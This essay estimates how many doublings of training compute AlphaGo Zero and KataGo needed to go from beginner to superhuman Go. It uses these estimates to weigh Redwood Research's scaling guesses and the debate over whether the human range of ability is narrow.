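The number of doublings between later milestones doesn't depend on this choice, so estimates of widths within the human range are more reliable. They still depend on how efficiently the program used its early compute. lightvector explains that KataGo at first generated many more games than it needed, because its GPUs kept playing thousands in parallel while they waited for the next network. Generating fewer games at the start would have reduced the compute needed to reach the beginner stage by a larger factor than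 the compute needed to reach later stages, so the early part of the human range would span more doublings.

### Two ways to measure each segment

The direct method compares the compute used at two milestones in one training run. For AlphaGo Zero, the paper's text gives only the ends of the human range, at hours 3 and 36. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates by eye from the paper's chart that AlphaGo Zero reached about 2,400 Elo at hour 15 and 4,000 at hour 40. Interpolating on a logarithmic time axis then puts 1 dan strength near hour 10 and ordinary professional strength near hour 25.

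It is hard to say when KataGo was a beginner. At 20,000 games, lightvector saw that the newer network had learned to let its opponent "squeeze the toothpaste", a beginner's habit of pushing along behind a line of stones and making it longer. A forum member replied that his or her wife, about 7 kyu, still does this but is good at life and death. KataGo at 30,000 games had the opposite profile, spending many extra moves to kill a corner that was already dead. No single human rank fits such a player, so the table allows anything from 10,000 to 50,000 games for beginner level. These counts leave out the random seed games.

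The indirect method divides the Elo gap between two human levels by a measured Elo gain per doubling. The last column uses KataGo's gains against outside programs, 260 Elo per doubling of GPU time and 170 per doubling of network evaluations.

| Segment | AlphaGo Zero, by training time | KataGo, by GPU time | Human Elo gap ÷ slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25,000 games or 1,000 steps (AlphaGo Zero) or first 4,000 games (KataGo) to beginner | 3.0–4.9 | 1.3–3.6 | no usable figure |
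| Beginner to 1 dan | 1.7 | 2.5–4.8, to mid-amateur dan | 5.8–8.9 |
| 1 dan to professional | 1.3 | 1.7, from mid-amateur dan | 5.0–7.6 |
| Professional to superhuman | 0.6 | 1.3–2.5 | 2.4–3.7 |
| Beginner to superhuman | 3.6 | 5.5–9 | 13–20 |

The ranges in the last column reflect only the choice of slope. If the amateur ranks are as wide as the original European formula implies, going from beginner to superhuman takes 21 to 32 doublings. The first row of the indirect method is empty because the gap between random play and a beginner could be anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 Elo.

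The indirect method gives much larger numbers in the amateur rows because its slopes come from Wu's ratings, which start with a network that was already a strong amateur. KataGo improved much faster below that level. If that first network finished between European 5 dan and 7 dan, it had gained roughly 2,000 to 2,350 Elo since beginner level in 3 to 5.3 doublings, or about 380 to 780 Elo per doubling. Applying 170 or 260 Elo per doubling to the kyu ranks therefore overstates how many doublings they span, probably by a factor of two or more.

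AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in the fewest doublings because DeepMind trained one large network throughout, while KataGo's small early networks reached amateur strength with little compute. Starting with a small network increases the number of doublings needed to cross the range, even though it reduces the total compute used in training.

The number of doublings also depends on the unit of compute. KataGo's run from beginner to superhuman spans about 8 to 11 doublings of network evaluations, compared with 5.5 to 9 of GPU time. For a developer who wants to know how much a larger budget would improve an agent, KataGo's figures are probably a better guide than AlphaGo Zero's, since people who increase a budget usually increase the size of the network as well.

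### Strong amateur to superhuman in KataGo

KataGo's 19-day run allows a direct count for the upper part of the range, using the strength labels that Wu gave its networks. The 6×96 network ("strong or top amateur") finished after 12 GPU-days of self-play, the 10×128 network (strong professional) after 28, and the 15×192 network (superhuman) after 164. The two widths are

$$\log_2\frac{28}{12} = 1.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{164}{12} = 3.8$$

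so KataGo needed 1.2 doublings to go from strong amateur to strong professional, and at most 3.8 to become superhuman. The second figure is a maximum because the 15×192 label describes the network at the end of its stage. It may have passed the best humans days earlier.

KataGo's first serious run, in February 2019, ended at a level described in its repository as "up to just barely superhuman". The 19-day run passed that level after three and a half days. By then 16 GPUs had generated games for two days and 24 for another day and a half. That makes $16 \times 2 + 24 \times 1.5 = 68$ GPU-days, which is 2.5 doublings after the 6×96 network. Because of the words "up to", the February network may have been slightly weaker than the best humans, so 2.5 isn't a strict minimum. A reasonable estimate is 2.5 to 3.8 doublings. Including the GPUs that trained and tested the networks changes either end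 by about 0.1, but counting network evaluations instead of GPU-days gives about 4.6 to 6.2.

KataGo gained 947 Elo between its 6×96 network, labeled "strong or top amateur", and its 15×192 network, labeled "superhuman". The human scale puts 1,440 Elo between European 5 dan and Shin Jinseo, so if the 6×96 network was only 5 dan, the 15×192 network would be about 500 Elo weaker than Shin. It would come within about 150 Elo of him if the smaller network was closer to amateur 7 dan. The labels fit the human scale much better if "strong or top amateur" means top amateur. Starting from 5 dan would add perhaps another half to one doubling at the bottom of the range.

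KataGo's third run probably crossed the same stretch in fewer doublings. Its 6-block network was about as strong as the earlier run's. Interpolating between the repository's ratings for both runs suggests that the third run reached the February network's level after about 2.6 days, or 1.8 doublings after its 6-block stage. This estimate is rough because the curve has so few points, but a different training recipe can evidently change the number of doublings needed to cross the stretch, not just the total compute.

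### Redwood Research's standard deviations

Redwood Research measures progress through the human range in standard deviations (SDs) of human ability within a field. Its rough guess for AI in general is 1.2 SDs for each tenfold increase in effective compute, "with huge error bars". It bases this mainly on exam scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on contest results for later reasoning models. It gets a faster rate from AlphaGo Zero, perhaps 2 to 4 SDs per tenfold increase.

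Redwood Research bases the AlphaGo Zero figure on the two ratings read off the chart. It takes 2,400 to be about the 1,000th best human player and 4,000 to be somewhat better than the best. If between 100,000 and a million people play seriously, moving from 1,000th to first is a gain of up to about 1.9 SDs. Going from hour 15 to hour 40 multiplies training time by 2.7, which is 0.43 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the gain is $1.9/0.43$, or about 4.5 SDs per tenfold increase. The post rounds this to "closer to 4" and then lowers it, partly because training runs in Go didn't always move through the human range that fast.

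A rating of 2,400 corresponds to about European 5 dan, several hundred points below the weakest professionals on Go Ratings, so more than 1,000 people are probably stronger. If a 2,400 player ranked 10,000th among a million, the distance to the top would be 2.4 SDs and the estimated rate would be 5.7 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. Redwood Research also warns that cuts in the learning rate can make progress look too fast, but AlphaGo Zero's first cut came too late to matter here, at about hour 41. Its warning about unsuitable network sizes does apply. The 40-block run seemingly needed more compute to reach both ratings, and in Hex a network too large for its early budget made a single run look steeper than the frontier.

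KataGo is a useful second case because its networks grew as training compute increased. If it also gained 1.9 SDs between strong amateur and superhuman, its rate was 1.7 to 2.5 SDs per tenfold increase in GPU time, or 1.0 to 1.4 per tenfold increase in evaluations. The second range includes Redwood Research's general guess of 1.2. The match may be a coincidence, especially if KataGo started as a top amateur and had less than 1.9 SDs to gain.

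The post also considers a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank among professionals by a factor of 20. Moving from 1,000th to first then takes $\log 1{,}000/\log 20 = 2.3$ tenfold increases. The table lists both rules alongside the counts from Go.

| Strong amateur to superhuman | Doublings |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, training time | 1.3–1.4 |
| KataGo, GPU time | 2.5–3.8 |
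| KataGo, network evaluations | 4.6–6.2 |
| Human Elo gap ÷ KataGo's slopes | 5.5–8.5 |
| Redwood Research, 1.2 SDs per tenfold | 5.3 |
| Redwood Research, 20-fold better rank per tenfold | 7.7 |

Redwood Research suspects that the rank rule is more accurate near the top of the human range, because machines have historically taken a long time to get through it. The direct counts from Go don't support this. They are all below 7.7, although only the evaluation count is a reasonably close match for either rule.

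### Is the human range narrow?

The case for a narrow human range goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he calls the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein, parochial. He draws a longer line instead, with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long stretch to their right.

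AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains, and then questions, the view that AI will soon pass the best humans once it matches the weakest. On this view, all human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals, so building a machine as capable as a weak human might be most of the work, with only a little more needed to match the best. People find the human range wide because they are within it themselves.

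AlphaGo Zero is probably the best example in Go of a single algorithm crossing the human range. It went from beginner play to beating AlphaGo Lee in 33 hours, with no new ideas added along the way. Hours are a poor measure of the range's width because they depend on DeepMind's hardware. On a single GPU, KataGo would have needed 56 to 152 days of self-play to go from strong amateur to superhuman.

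The opposing case relies on history. Grace dates the first Go program to 1968, beginner-level play to some time before 1987, and superhuman play to 2017. Go programs therefore took at most 19 years to reach the bottom of the human range and more than 30 years to cross it. The early dates are uncertain because they depend on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and by contributors to a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the early data are poor, since programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. But even if the dates were off by ten years, the crossing would still have taken about two decades rather than months.

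AI Impacts found similar histories in other games. Chess programs took about 40 years to improve from 1,300 Elo to 2,800. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and in 1994 the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found these histories convincing overall and asked how to reconcile them with Yudkowsky's argument, which still seemed like common sense.

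The similarity of human brains may be weaker evidence for a narrow range of ability than it seems. AI Impacts points out that harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve the brain's design. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. The worst runners are much slower than the best, even though their body plans are nearly the same. However, these points don't show that the range of ability is wide.

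Supporters of the view that the human range is wide also have to explain AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum post, does not count AlphaZero's few hours of self-play as evidence for a narrow range, because programs had reached weak human level in chess and Go decades earlier. It measures the crossing time from when the first machine reached that level, not from when the winning program began training. But it concedes that the self-play leap may be more relevant to forecasting how fast transformative AI would cross the range.

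That concession seems right, because the two sides are timing different things. Between 1987 and 2017, programmers replaced their algorithms several times, and hardware became much faster. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, hardware alone contributed 15 doublings over those three decades. We can't use that history to measure the width of the human range in training compute, because the older programs relied heavily on handcrafted knowledge and search. AlphaGo Zero's curve, meanwhile, leaves out the decades people spent finding an algorithm that could produce it.

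A method's learning curve is the better precedent if that method can keep improving from weak human level to beyond the best humans, but the calendar time that past progress took is a better guide if each stage needs new ideas. Even on a learning curve, a small number of doublings can take a long time. A single run on fixed hardware doubles its compute each time its running time doubles, but a developer who has to buy more hardware might double the compute budget every six months. At that pace, 3.6 doublings would take nearly two years, and 13 to 20 would take about 7 to 10 years.

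The width of the human range also depends on which people are included. Much of the range in Go separates people who have studied the game from those who haven't. If most people could reach 1 dan with serious training, differences in talent would account for at most the 1,940 Elo from 1 dan to Shin, a little over half of the range. AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence may differ from board game skill because training affects it less.

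### Other games and other tasks

The number of doublings needed to cross the human range can vary between games, because both the human Elo range and the Elo gained per doubling can differ. AI Impacts puts the human range in chess at about 2,000 Elo, from a beginner at 800 to a world champion at 2,800, compared with about 3,500 for Go. A program that gained 153 Elo per doubling, as Jones's Hex agents did, would cross the chess range in about 13 doublings. At 66 Elo per doubling, the rate Neumann and Gros measured in Connect Four, it would need about 30. Neither rate comes from chess, so these figures only illustrate how much the answer can vary.

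A self-play agent can generate as many games as its developer can pay for, and the rules score each one correctly. Few tasks outside games offer both advantages, so compute may stop being the limit well before a system reaches the level of the best humans. AI Impacts says that its best-documented examples are board games and that the pattern may be less common elsewhere. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, machines took only two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to beyond the best champion, though AI Impacts guesses at least a decade for the full range from beginner. It adds that past crossing times are less informative if future progress comes in a substantially different way, such as AI systems improving themselves.

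There may also be no single human range to cross. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against placing AI on a single scale of intelligence, because an AI system can be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Even within one domain, it can combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. On that view, the number of doublings between a weak human and the best depends on which ability the test measures. In Go, for example, KataGo is far above professional strength in ordinary games but lost almost every game to attack programs that most amateurs could beat.
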